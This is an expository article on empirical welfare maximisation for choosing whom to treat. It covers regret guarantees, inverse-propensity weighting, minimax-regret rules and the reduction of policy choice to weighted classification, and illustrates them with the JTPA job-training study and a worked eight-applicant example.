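# Empirical welfare maximisation and its regret guarantees

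## Choosing whom to treat when each person shows only one outcome

Empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) is a statistical method for deciding who should receive a treatment, such as a drug, a subsidy or a place on a course. The user lists the policies that an agency or clinic could run, uses past data to estimate the average outcome each would produce in the population, and adopts the policy with the highest estimate. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, set out the method for economists and proved an upper limit on how far, on average, the chosen policy falls short of the best one on the list. Their first draft dates from 2015 and the journal version from 2018. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the econometric literature, credits them with starting a second wave of research on choosing policies from data.

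Kitagawa and Tetenov tried the method on job training, the example used throughout. The US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid for services to help poor adults and young people into work. To find out whether the services worked, researchers randomly assigned over 20,000 people who applied in 16 local areas between 1987 and 1989, according to the Upjohn Institute's *The National JTPA Study* (1993). One group could use the services, and the other had to wait 18 months. Now suppose an agency has those records and more new applicants than places. It knows each applicant's schooling and past earnings, and must decide whom to admit.

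### The outcome nobody sees

No record shows what training did for any single applicant. For someone who got a place, the records contain earnings after training, but nobody can know what that person would have earned without it.

Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes, a notation that Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, trace to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Each person has two outcomes, $Y_1$ with treatment and $Y_0$ without. Let $D = 1$ if the person received treatment and $D = 0$ if not. The data contain only

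$$Y = D\,Y_1 + (1-D)\,Y_0 .$$

The effect of treatment on that person is $Y_1 - Y_0$, but we can observe only one of the two terms. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, so we can observe the year-end test score under only one of them.

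Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of each individual's effect. We observe $Y_1$ for some people and $Y_0$ for others, and if the two groups are alike, the difference between their means estimates the average effect. An average is acceptable to a policy maker because a policy applies to groups of people.

The notation assumes that each person has exactly one $Y_1$ and one $Y_0$, whatever happens to everybody else. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, point out that this assumption fails when people compete for resources. Job training can violate it, since a trained applicant may take a vacancy that an untrained one would have filled.

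### Policies, welfare and regret

Let $X$ stand for the characteristics the agency observes. A policy is a function that assigns treatment or no treatment to each value of $X$, so one can describe it by the set $G$ of values that lead to treatment. Its welfare is the average outcome in the population if the agency applied it to everyone:

$$W(G) = E\big[\,Y_1 \cdot 1\{X \in G\} + Y_0 \cdot 1\{X \notin G\}\,\big],$$

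where $1\{\cdot\}$ equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The "outcome" is whatever the policy maker cares about. Kitagawa and Tetenov subtract 774 dollars, the average cost of services per person assigned, from the earnings of those whom the JTPA study assigned to treatment, and they note that a concave transformation of income would build in a dislike of inequality.

The conditional treatment effect $\tau(x) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X = x]$ is the average effect among people with characteristics $x$. With it, welfare splits into a part that no policy can change and a part that the choice of $G$ controls:

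$$W(G) = E[Y_0] + E\big[\tau(X)\cdot 1\{X \in G\}\big].$$

A policy maker who knew $\tau$ and faced no restrictions would treat everyone with $\tau(x) \ge 0$. This policy is called the first best. Most policy makers face restrictions, and the set of policies open to them is called the policy class, $\mathcal{G}$. The policy in $\mathcal{G}$ with the highest welfare, $W^*_{\mathcal{G}} = \max_{G \in \mathcal{G}} W(G)$, is called the best in class. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains the first best, it is also the best in class.

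Regret is the shortfall of a chosen policy $\hat G$ from the best in class, averaged over the samples that chance might have produced:

$$\text{regret} = W^*_{\mathcal{G}} - E\big[W(\hat G)\big].$$

Regret here is an average over samples, so it describes the procedure and, as Opocher stresses, offers no assurance about the one recommendation that the actual sample yields. It is also measured against the best policy in the class, which can be a good deal worse than the first best. If the class contains only one policy, regret is zero however bad that policy is. Kitagawa and Tetenov acknowledge that a richer class can raise $W^*_{\mathcal{G}}$ but never lower it, and that their measure ignores any such gain.

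Such a benchmark is acceptable because the restrictions usually come from outside the statistics. A legislator has to write eligibility into a statute that officials can apply and applicants can check. In their JTPA application, Kitagawa and Tetenov use years of education and earnings in the year before assignment. They leave out race, gender and age because policy makers usually cannot base assignment on them, even where effects differ. They also want characteristics that an office can verify, since the estimates are undermined if applicants can misreport a trait to get a place. Athey and Wager mention emergency medics and police officers, who have to decide quickly in the field and might use a simple decision tree. Zhou (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, adds that health-care decision makers often need a rule they can interpret or defend as fair. Typical classes are therefore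 simple, such as the linear rules and trees of limited depth listed in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025).

In these cases, measuring regret against the first best would blame the statistician for welfare lost because of the statute. That seems a fair reason to measure regret against the best rule the statute allows, provided that somebody else examines how large that loss is.

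### From observed outcomes to welfare

$W(G)$ contains both potential outcomes, and the data contain one per person. Two assumptions close the gap.

Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same observed characteristics, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes:

$$(Y_0, Y_1) \perp D \mid X .$$

Assigning training by lottery guarantees that treatment is independent of potential outcomes. If caseworkers quietly steer the more motivated applicants into training, this condition fails, and the estimates mix the effect of training with the effect of motivation, however large the sample.

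Overlap requires that people of every kind had a real chance of both treatment and no treatment. The propensity score $e(x) = P(D = 1 \mid X = x)$ is the probability that a person with characteristics $x$ received treatment, and for some constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$\kappa \le e(x) \le 1 - \kappa \quad \text{for all } x .$$

Without overlap, the data hold little or no information about one of the two outcomes for some group. Rosenbaum and Rubin, who introduced the propensity score, call unconfoundedness and overlap together "strongly ignorable" treatment assignment, though they require only $0 < e(x) < 1$.

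Given both, a short calculation recovers the mean of $Y_1$ from treated people alone:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\!\left[\frac{Y D}{e(X)} \,\Big|\, X\right] &= \frac{E[\,Y_1 D \mid X\,]}{e(X)} && \text{since } Y = Y_1 \text{ whenever } D = 1\\
&= \frac{E[\,Y_1 \mid X\,]\; E[\,D \mid X\,]}{e(X)} && \text{by unconfoundedness}\\
&= E[\,Y_1 \mid X\,] && \text{since } E[D \mid X] = e(X) > 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

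The same steps with $1 - D$ and $1 - e(X)$ give $E[Y_0 \mid X]$. Use the first result inside $G$ and the second outside it, average over $X$, and welfare depends only on things the data record:

$$W(G) = E\!\left[\frac{Y D}{e(X)}\, 1\{X \in G\} + \frac{Y(1-D)}{1-e(X)}\, 1\{X \notin G\}\right].$$

The inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) identity divides each person's observed outcome by the probability of the treatment they received, so that each person also represents similar people who received the other treatment. In the JTPA sample, two in three applicants got access to the services, so a treated person's earnings count 1.5 times and an untreated person's count three times.

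EWM replaces the expectation with the sample average over $n$ people and maximises it over the class:

$$\hat G_{EWM} \in \arg\max_{G \in \mathcal{G}} W_n(G), \qquad W_n(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{Y_i D_i}{e(X_i)}\, 1\{X_i \in G\} + \frac{Y_i (1-D_i)}{1-e(X_i)}\, 1\{X_i \notin G\}\right].$$

The method needs only a ranking of the policies in the class, which is much easier to get from the data than an accurate estimate of $\tau(x)$.

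### Eight applicants

An invented example with eight applicants illustrates the method. Two applicants fall in each of four bands of past earnings, from $X = 1$ (lowest) to $X = 4$. A coin toss in each band decided which of the two got training, so the propensity score is 1/2 everywhere. The outcomes are later earnings in thousands of dollars.

| Band $X$ | Trained applicant | Untrained applicant | Difference |
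|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | +1 |

By law, the agency can only set an earnings ceiling $t$ and train everyone with $X \le t$. That leaves five candidates, from $t = 0$ (train nobody) to $t = 4$ (train everybody). To estimate the welfare of $t = 2$, we keep the people whose actual treatment matches that policy. The trained applicants in bands 1 and 2 and the untrained ones in bands 3 and 4 do, and they earned 10, 8, 9 and 8. Their earnings count double because each person had a one-half chance of receiving the treatment they got, and the other four people count as zero. The estimate is $2 \times 35 / 8 = 8.75$. The same method gives estimates for the other four ceilings.

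| Ceiling $t$ | Earnings that count | Sum | Estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 6, 9, 8 | 27 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 10, 6, 9, 8 | 33 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 10, 8, 9, 8 | 35 | **8.75** |
| 3 | 10, 8, 5, 8 | 31 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 5, 9 | 32 | 8.00 |

EWM compares every candidate and picks $t = 2$. The estimates rise, fall and rise again, so a search that stopped at the first dip would have found the maximum here only by luck.

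A limit on places can change which policy is best. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that when a policy makes more people eligible than there are places, a lottery among them decides who is treated, which reduces the policy's gain. Without a limit, the ceilings $t = 1$ to $4$ gain 1.50, 2.00, 1.00 and 1.25 relative to training nobody. With places for one applicant in four, $t = 1$ keeps its whole gain of 1.50, $t = 2$ keeps half of its gain, or 1.00, and the two looser ceilings fall to about 0.33 and 0.31, so the agency should admit only the lowest band.

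If places are unlimited again and the agency can choose freely in each band, it would train bands 1, 2 and 4, skip band 3, and reach an estimated welfare of $36/4 = 9.00$. If the table gave the true averages, this free choice would be the first best, and the ceiling would lower welfare by 0.25 per person. EWM's regret would still be zero, because no ceiling does better than $t = 2$. Opocher pictures such shortfalls as the compensation a policy maker would owe if each wrongly assigned person had to be paid the size of the effect. Under $t = 3$ the agency wrongly trains band 3 (effect −4) and wrongly turns away band 4 (effect +1). The compensation is $(4 + 1)/4 = 1.25$ per person, which equals the gap between the welfare of 7.75 under $t = 3$ and the first best of 9.00. Measured against the best ceiling, the shortfall is 1.00.

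But the table does not give true averages. The only evidence for training band 4 is that one trained person earned 9 and one untrained person earned 8. If the trained person had earned 7, free choice would have led to the same policy as the ceiling.

The general danger is clearer when training has no effect. Suppose every applicant earns 6 or 8 with equal chance, trained or not, so that every policy has a true welfare of 7. Free choice takes the higher of the two earnings in each band, which averages 7.50, so it overstates welfare by 0.50. The winning ceiling overstates it by 0.37 on average. With a hundred bands and still one pair in each, free choice overstates welfare by the same 0.50, because every new pair brings a new decision, while the ceiling's overstatement drops to 0.10. The error is harmless here because all policies are equally good, but when effects differ, the same noise leads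 to bad assignments.

### Measuring the size of a policy class

The usual measure of how much freedom a class of policies allows is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Counting the policies would not work, because a ceiling on earnings is a simple rule even though it can take infinitely many values. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing them into treated and untreated, some policy in the class produces that division. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

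The ceilings have dimension 1. A ceiling of $t = 2$ treats an applicant in band 2 and $t = 1$ does not, so the dimension is at least 1. Two applicants, for example in bands 1 and 3, can be divided in four ways, but no ceiling treats band 3 and leaves out band 1. The same argument holds for any two values, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use it to show that thresholds on the whole number line also have dimension 1. The class that allows any choice over the four bands contains 16 policies and shatters all four bands, so its dimension is 4. With a hundred bands its dimension would be 100, while that of the ceilings would still be 1.

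Straight-line rules in two variables treat everyone on one side of a line, for instance when a weighted sum of education and past earnings exceeds a cutoff. Their dimension is 3, because lines can split three applicants in all eight ways if the three do not lie on one line, but cannot split any four in all sixteen ways. If one of the four sits inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates that one from the rest. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. Kitagawa and Tetenov give the general figure, $d + 1$ for linear rules in $d$ variables. With a single variable the dimension is 2, one more than for the ceilings, because a linear rule can also treat people above the cutoff.

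In all these cases the VC dimension grows roughly with the number of adjustable parameters, but this pattern is typical of simple classes and doesn't always hold. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of rules based on a sine wave that has one adjustable parameter and can shatter sets of any size. An agency choosing among these rules would therefore be using a class with infinite VC dimension.

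The regret bound that Kitagawa and Tetenov proved for EWM grows with $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ is the VC dimension of the set of allowed rules and $n$ is the sample size. If an agency replaces an earnings ceiling ($v = 1$) with a straight-line cutoff in earnings and education ($v = 3$), the bound rises by a factor of about 1.7, and the agency needs three times as many people in the trial to bring the bound back to its original value.

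## Treatment choice before EWM, 2003 to 2015

Before Kitagawa and Tetenov proposed EWM, economists, computer scientists and biostatisticians were working on how to choose a policy from data. The economists studied which procedure has the smallest regret when the population distribution is unknown. The computer scientists and biostatisticians turned the choice of a policy into a binary classification problem. EWM uses the economists' regret criterion and much of the mathematics of classification.

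### Judging a procedure by its maximum regret

Regret depends on both the population and the procedure. Training every applicant has no regret if training helps them all and a great deal if it helps nobody, and the agency doesn't know which case it faces. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald set out a general approach to this problem, which is to list every population that seems possible, work out each procedure's average performance in each one, and apply some criterion to the results. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) applied this approach to a planner who has data from a randomised experiment. He compared procedures by their maximum regret, meaning their regret in whichever possible population makes it largest. The minimax-regret rule is the procedure with the smallest maximum regret.

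Bayesian and maximin criteria were alternatives to maximum regret. A Bayesian planner averages over the possible populations, but needs a probability for each. A maximin planner chooses the procedure whose lowest possible welfare is highest. Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, give a simple case where this goes wrong. Suppose an old drug cures half of all patients and a trial has tested a new one. In some possible population the new drug is worse, so any rule that ever adopts it does worse there than the rule that never does. The maximin planner therefore rejects the new drug whatever the trial shows. Leonard Savage, who proposed the regret criterion in 1951, called the maximin approach "ultra-pessimistic". Always refusing the new drug has a high maximum regret, because the drug might cure everyone, and refusing it would then lose 0.5 cures per patient.

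The regret criterion also has a drawback, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option can change which of the original options minimises maximum regret, even if nobody would choose the new one.

### The conditional empirical success rule

Manski studied what he called the conditional empirical success rule. The planner divides people into cells by their observed characteristics, compares the sample means of treated and untreated people within each cell, and gives everyone in the cell whichever treatment did better. In the example of the eight applicants, free choice in each earnings band applies this rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that the rule amounts to EWM with a policy class that contains every combination of cells, and with the share of people treated in each cell as the propensity score.

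The benchmark here is the first best. The rule can fall short of it because the cells lump together people who need different treatments, or because the sample means come out in the wrong order. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Manski's bound on maximum regret has one term for each:

$$
\underbrace{\sum_{v} P(v)\,\rho(v)}_{\text{coarse cells}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{e^{-1/2}}{2}\sum_{v} P(v)\Big[\sum_{x \in v} P(x \mid v)^2\Big(\frac{1}{N_{1x}}+\frac{1}{N_{0x}}\Big)\Big]^{1/2}}_{\text{sampling}} .
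$$

Here $v$ indexes the cells, $x$ indexes the finer characteristics inside a cell, and $N_{1x}$ and $N_{0x}$ count the treated and untreated people with characteristics $x$. When the fine characteristics in a cell are divided into two groups as evenly as possible, $\rho(v)$ is the smaller group's share of the cell's population.

The sampling term comes from a short argument. Take one cell without finer characteristics, in which one treatment has a mean outcome higher by $\delta$. The rule errs only if noise reverses the order of the two sample means. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 for averages of bounded variables limits the chance of such a reversal, and since each error costs $\delta$,

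$$
\text{regret} \;\le\; \delta \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{2\delta^2}{s}\Big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_0}.
$$

Choosing the wrong treatment does little harm when $\delta$ is tiny and rarely happens when $\delta$ is large. The bound is therefore largest in between, at $\delta = \sqrt{s}/2$, where it equals $e^{-1/2}\sqrt{s}/2$. With 100 people per arm, $s = 0.02$, and the sampling term is $0.607 \times 0.141 / 2 \approx 0.043$. If the outcome is having a job a year later, the rule loses at most 4.3 jobs per hundred people through sampling error, and the bound is highest when the two treatments truly differ by about seven jobs per hundred.

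This figure is cautious. In *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, Ishihara and Kurisu (2024) model each estimated effect as normally distributed, which gives a maximum regret in one cell of about 0.17 times the standard error. With 100 people per arm and outcomes between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.071, so the maximum regret is about 0.012. Hoeffding's inequality therefore overstates the loss about three and a half times here, but it holds for any sample size.

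The bound also shows how the sampling term grows with the number of cells. Suppose $n$ people are split equally among $K$ cells, half of the people in each cell are treated, and there are no finer characteristics within cells. Each arm of a cell then has $n/(2K)$ people, and the sampling term becomes $e^{-1/2}\sqrt{K/n}$. The class of all combinations of the $K$ cells has VC dimension $K$, so the sampling term is proportional to the square root of VC dimension over sample size, as in the EWM guarantee.

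### How finely to divide people

Merging cells reduces the sampling term but increases the loss from coarseness, which more data cannot remove. Suppose half the people in a cell gain one unit from treatment and the other half lose one. The first-best rule treats only those who gain, for an average gain of 0.5 per person, while a rule that must treat the whole cell alike has an average gain of zero.

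Manski used the two terms to ask how large an experiment must be before it is better to treat the groups separately. For two groups of equal size, any rule that pools them has a maximum regret of at least 0.5. Separate rules with one person per arm in each group have a lower sampling term, $0.607 \times \sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.43$. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the loss from pooling is 0.1, and 19 people per arm in each group are enough for separate rules to do better. Manski took such results as a sign that researchers pool their data too readily.

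One person per arm seems too little data to justify treating two groups differently, and the calculation depends on a worst case in which one group gains as much as anyone could and the other loses as much. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, determined how far this reasoning extends.

### Stoye's no-data result

Stoye calculated the minimax-regret rule exactly instead of relying on bounds. Without covariates (observed characteristics), the rule is reasonable. When outcomes are successes or failures and a coin toss assigned each person in the experiment to an arm, the planner subtracts failures from successes in each arm and chooses the arm with the higher balance, tossing a coin for ties. If the new treatment succeeds in the only patient who received it, that arm's balance is 1. If the old treatment succeeds in eight of ten patients, that arm's balance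 is 6, so the planner keeps the old treatment despite its lower success rate. When the arms are the same size, the rule chooses the treatment with the higher success rate.

Stoye assumed nothing about how treatment effects at one covariate value relate to effects at another, and found that the minimax-regret rule then uses only data from people with exactly the same covariate value as the person to be treated. If a covariate is continuous, as past earnings in dollars and cents nearly are, the chance that anyone in the sample shares a new applicant's exact value is zero. The rule therefore treats each applicant with probability one half, whatever the experiment found. If the planner knows the average outcome without treatment, the rule still ignores the sample, but the probability depends on that average. For example, where the average is 0.7, the rule treats with probability 0.3.

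In his proof, Stoye treats the problem as a game between the planner and an imaginary opponent, "nature", who picks the population. The minimax-regret rule is the planner's best reply to nature's most damaging way of choosing a population at random. If the assumptions do not link the groups, nature can draw each group's effects independently, so data on one group carry no information about another.

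An example shows why no cleverer procedure escapes. Divide people into $K$ equally common bands. In each band, nature tosses a fair coin. Heads, and treatment raises everyone's outcome in the band from 0 to 1; tails, and it lowers everyone's from 1 to 0. One record from a band reveals its coin, but $n$ records leave at least $K - n$ bands without any. In those bands every decision has an even chance of being wrong, at a cost of 1, so the average regret of any procedure over all the coin tosses is at least

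$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{n}{K}\Big).$$

The maximum regret over populations is at least the average, so with 10,000 records and a million bands it is at least 0.495. A continuous covariate allows any number of bands, which raises the lower limit to 0.5 for any sample size. A planner who tosses a coin for each applicant never has a regret above 0.5, because no effect exceeds 1, so no rule has a lower maximum regret. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, concludes that minimax regret in experiments stays constant however large the sample becomes.

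Stoye did not recommend the rule. He remarked that medical researchers would hardly want to ignore everything they had learned from white patients when treating black patients, unless samples were extremely large. He also used the finding to challenge the case for finer groups, calling the earlier result "merely an approximation of a much stronger, and pathological, one". He took seriously the possibility that minimax regret is a bad criterion, but the fault seems to lie mainly with the set of populations treated as possible. The result depends on absurd ones, such as a population in which training helps people who earned 5,000 dollars last year, harms those who earned 5,001 and helps those who earned 5,002.

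Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, assumed that the average outcome under each treatment differs between any two covariate values by at most some number $\kappa$. For a given sample size, the minimax-regret rule ignores the covariate when $\kappa$ is below one threshold and treats every covariate value separately when $\kappa$ is above a second, higher threshold. Both thresholds shrink like one over the square root of the sample size, so larger experiments justify finer distinctions between covariate values.

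The exact rule between the thresholds is unknown. For that range, Ishihara and Kurisu propose taking a weighted average of a group's own estimate and the mean of all the groups' estimates, and treating the group if the result is positive. The four earnings bands of the earlier example had differences of +6, +2, −4 and +1, with a mean of 1.25, so band 3 stays untrained unless the weight on its own estimate drops below about 0.24. The weight depends on how much effects can vary across groups, and Ishihara and Kurisu prove that this compromise has a lower maximum regret than either extreme when that variation is moderate. The planner has to set the limit on variation from outside knowledge because it cannot be chosen from the data.

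Stoye measured regret against a first-best policy that may follow any pattern, however intricate. Tetenov calls this "an unreasonable benchmark for public policies". EWM avoids the no-data result by limiting the policies and measuring regret against the best of those allowed.

### The sign rule and the 5% test

If the only decision is whether to offer a treatment such as training to everybody, the obvious rule is to offer it when its estimated effect is positive. Hirano and Porter proved in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (working paper 2006, journal version 2009) that, in one sense, no other rule improves on this sign rule.

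They had to look at small effects. If the true effect is any fixed number other than zero, a large enough sample makes errors vanishingly rare under every sensible rule, and there is nothing left to compare. So they let the effect shrink with the sample size, as $h/\sqrt{n}$ for some fixed $h$, which keeps the decision difficult. In large samples the problem then resembles one in which the planner sees a single normally distributed estimate with mean $h$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Adopting when the estimate exceeds a cutoff $T$ gives

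$$
\text{regret}(h) = \begin{cases} h\,\Phi\big((T-h)/\sigma\big) & \text{if } h > 0 \quad \text{(a useful treatment rejected)}\\[2pt] |h|\,\Phi\big((h-T)/\sigma\big) & \text{if } h \le 0 \quad \text{(a harmful treatment adopted)}, \end{cases}
$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A higher cutoff reduces the losses from harmful treatments and increases those from rejecting useful ones. At $T = 0$ the two worst cases are equal, at $0.17\sigma$, and any other cutoff makes one of them larger. Hirano and Porter showed that, as the sample grows, no other way of using the data has a smaller worst case in the neighbourhood of zero, provided that the estimate of the effect is an efficient one. The result says little about small samples, where Stoye found that the exact rule can look quite different.

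Most institutions require a statistically significant effect instead of following the sign rule. Manski notes that the US Food and Drug Administration uses a one-sided test when approving new drugs. Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (2012) worked out what preference would justify this practice. Tetenov multiplied the maximum regret from mistaken adoption by a number $K$ and looked for the cutoff that minimises the larger of this product and the maximum regret from mistaken rejection. With $K = 1$, this gives the sign rule. A larger $K$ raises the cutoff, and a one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to $K \approx 102$. For a 1% test, $K$ is about 970, according to Opocher.

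For the JTPA study, Tetenov reports an average effect on 30-month earnings of $1,157 per applicant, with a 95% confidence interval from $513 to $1,801, which implies a standard error of about $329. Subtracting the cost of $774 leaves an estimated net gain of $383. Putting that standard error into the formulas above gives the following amounts in dollars per applicant.

| Rule | Adopt if the estimated net gain exceeds | Maximum regret from adopting a harmful programme | Maximum regret from rejecting a useful one |
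|---|---|---|---|
| Sign rule | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| 5% one-sided test | 540 | 2.69 | 275 |
| 1% one-sided test | 764 | 0.43 | 415 |

The sign rule leads to adopting the programme, and both tests lead to turning it down. To turn it down on this evidence, an agency would have to weigh a dollar lost through mistaken adoption about 24 times as heavily as a dollar of missed benefit. Few people would defend such a ratio for job training, but there is a serious argument for testing in other settings. Tetenov's later *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), as summarised in slides from cemmap, a London research centre, models a regulator facing self-interested applicants who know more than it does about their own proposals. A demanding test discourages applicants with bad proposals, and it is a minimax strategy for a regulator who could otherwise expect a large number of them.

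Manski, Hirano and Porter choose treatment separately for each cell. An agency that can only set an earnings ceiling cannot choose this way, because a ceiling that admits earnings band 3 also admits bands 1 and 2. It needs to compare whole policies, which it can do with tools from classification.

### Choosing a policy as weighted classification

A classifier learns from examples with known labels to predict the labels of new cases. In policy choice nobody knows the right label, but one can construct a stand-in. Give each person the score

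$$
\Gamma_i = \begin{cases} \;\;\,Y_i \,/\, e(X_i) & \text{if person } i \text{ received treatment}\\[2pt] -\,Y_i \,/\, \big(1-e(X_i)\big) & \text{if not.} \end{cases}
$$

The calculation behind the IPW identity shows that, among people with characteristics $x$, the scores average to the treatment effect $\tau(x)$. The estimated gain from policy $G$, compared with treating nobody, is the sum of the scores inside $G$, divided by $n$. Now let the label $Z_i$ be the sign of the score, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\pi_G(X_i)$ be $+1$ if the policy treats person $i$ and $-1$ if it doesn't. For every person,

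$$
\Gamma_i\, 1\{X_i \in G\} = \max(\Gamma_i, 0) - |\Gamma_i|\, 1\{Z_i \ne \pi_G(X_i)\}.
$$

To check this, take a positive score. If the policy treats the person, both sides equal $\Gamma_i$; if it does not, both are zero. With a negative score, treating gives $-|\Gamma_i|$ on both sides, and not treating gives zero. Since $\max(\Gamma_i, 0)$ does not involve the policy, averaging over the sample gives

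$$
\arg\max_{G \in \mathcal{G}} W_n(G) = \arg\min_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |\Gamma_i|\, 1\{Z_i \ne \pi_G(X_i)\} .
$$

The policy with the highest estimated welfare is the classifier with the lowest weighted error, where each person's weight is the absolute value of their score.

In the example of the eight applicants, the propensity score is 1/2, so a trained person who earned 10 has the label "train" and weight 20, and an untrained person who earned 9 has the label "don't train" and weight 18. A ceiling of $t = 2$ misclassifies the trained people in bands 3 and 4 and the untrained people in bands 1 and 2. Their weights are 10, 18, 8 and 12, so the weighted error is $48/8 = 6$. The positive scores sum to 64, or 8 per applicant, so the gain is $8 - 6 = 2.00$, as before.

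When all outcomes are positive, each person's label is the treatment they received. The classifier learns to predict the experiment's assignments, and its errors count more for people who did well. These labels are very noisy measures of the best treatment, because an applicant who earned a lot without training may have earned more with it.

### Reductions to ordinary classification

Bianca Zadrozny's doctoral thesis, *Policy Mining* (2003), was among the first works to use this connection. Its algorithms turn data on treatments and outcomes into an ordinary classification sample, so an analyst can run any classification program on it. If the program cannot handle weights, the analyst can keep each record with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, the record with weight 20 always stays, and a record with weight 8 stays 40% of the time. The expected error among the kept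 records is then proportional to the weighted error, so a program that does well on them also does well on the original problem. Zadrozny did not state how fast regret falls as the sample grows.

In *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2009), Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford subtract one half from outcomes between 0 and 1 before weighting them. An outcome of 0.9 then counts as mild evidence for the treatment received, and an outcome of 0.2 as evidence for the other one. With coin-toss assignment and a single cell, this reproduces Stoye's minimax-regret rule, because successes minus failures is twice the sum of the outcomes after the subtraction. Their theorem bounds the welfare loss relative to the first best by the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier, multiplied by one less than the number of treatments. This factor is one with two treatments, and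 they prove that no other reduction to binary classification has a smaller one.

For unrestricted classifiers, the welfare loss goes to zero if the classifier's excess error does. But a restricted class, such as the earnings ceilings, may contain no classifier close to the best possible one. The excess error then never goes to zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee about how the chosen ceiling compares with the best ceiling. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that Beygelzimer and Langford considered no restrictions on the policies and did not study rates.

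### Two methods from biostatistics

Min Qian and Susan Murphy's *Performance Guarantees for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2011) did contain a rate. They predict outcomes by a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and treat everyone whose predicted outcome is better with treatment. Such a plug-in rule errs only for people whose estimated effect $\hat\tau$ has the wrong sign, and for them the true effect is no larger than the estimation error. It follows that

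$$
\text{welfare loss} = E\big[|\tau(X)|\, 1\{\text{wrong sign}\}\big] \le E\,|\hat\tau(X) - \tau(X)| \le \sqrt{E\big(\hat\tau(X)-\tau(X)\big)^2}.
$$

Accurate regressions therefore give good policies. The welfare loss in Qian and Murphy's theorem falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, and faster if few people have effects close to zero. But the theorem assumes that a few terms describe average outcomes well. If they don't, the regression may be accurate for people with large effects, whose best treatment is already clear, and get the sign of the effect wrong for people with effects near zero.

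Baqun Zhang, Anastasios Tsiatis and colleagues avoided this dependence in *A Robust Method for Estimating Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2012). They fix the form of the policy, for instance "treat if age is above one number and a blood marker is below another", and search for the numbers that maximise estimated welfare. The search uses a doubly robust estimate, which stays consistent if either the outcome model or the propensity score is right. The method differs from EWM only in its welfare estimate. In their simulations, it did better than weighting by estimated propensity scores, but they did not prove a theorem on how regret depends on the sample size or the richness of the policies.

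### Learning from logged decisions

Websites collect data of a similar kind. A search engine or advertising system shows a user one of many possible results, often with some randomness, and records what it showed, the probability of that choice and whether the user clicked. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims, in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), proposed a way to learn a new policy from such logs. They start from the IPW estimate but add a penalty for its variance, choosing the policy that maximises

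$$
\hat W(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}},
$$

with $\lambda$ set by the user. (They state it as minimising a loss, and they cap very large weights.)

Suppose a log holds 1,000 records. Policy A always makes a choice that the old system made half the time. Of the 500 matching records, 250 ended in a click, so the estimated click rate is $250 \times 2/1000 = 0.50$. Policy B always makes a choice that the old system made once in a hundred times. Six of the ten matching records ended in a click, so the estimate is $6 \times 100/1000 = 0.60$. Maximising the estimate selects B, based on only ten matching records. The standard errors are about 0.03 for A and 0.24 for B. Subtracting $\lambda$ standard errors from each estimate, with $\lambda = 1$, gives 0.47 for A and 0.36 for B, so the penalised criterion selects A.

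Their theorem gives an upper bound on the true loss that holds with high probability for every policy in the class at once. The bound includes the variance term, which justifies the penalty. However, the theorem does not bound regret, and it has no matching lower bound to show that other methods could not do better. Later work on pessimism developed the idea of penalising policies with uncertain estimates.

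### Convex substitutes and restricted classes

Finding the classifier with the fewest weighted errors is a hard search. The error jumps whenever a person changes sides, and, as with the ceilings in the earlier example, a search can get stuck on a policy that only beats its neighbours. Classification programs usually avoid this by replacing the error count with a smoother loss. The classifier gives each person a real-valued score $f(X)$ and treats those with $f(X) \ge 0$. Instead of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the hinge loss charges

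$$
\max\big(0,\; 1 - Z f(X)\big),
$$

which is zero if $f$ has the right sign and is at least 1 in size, and grows in a straight line as $f$ moves in the wrong direction. The total is convex in $f$, so a computer can find its lowest point reliably. Such a replacement is known as a surrogate loss.

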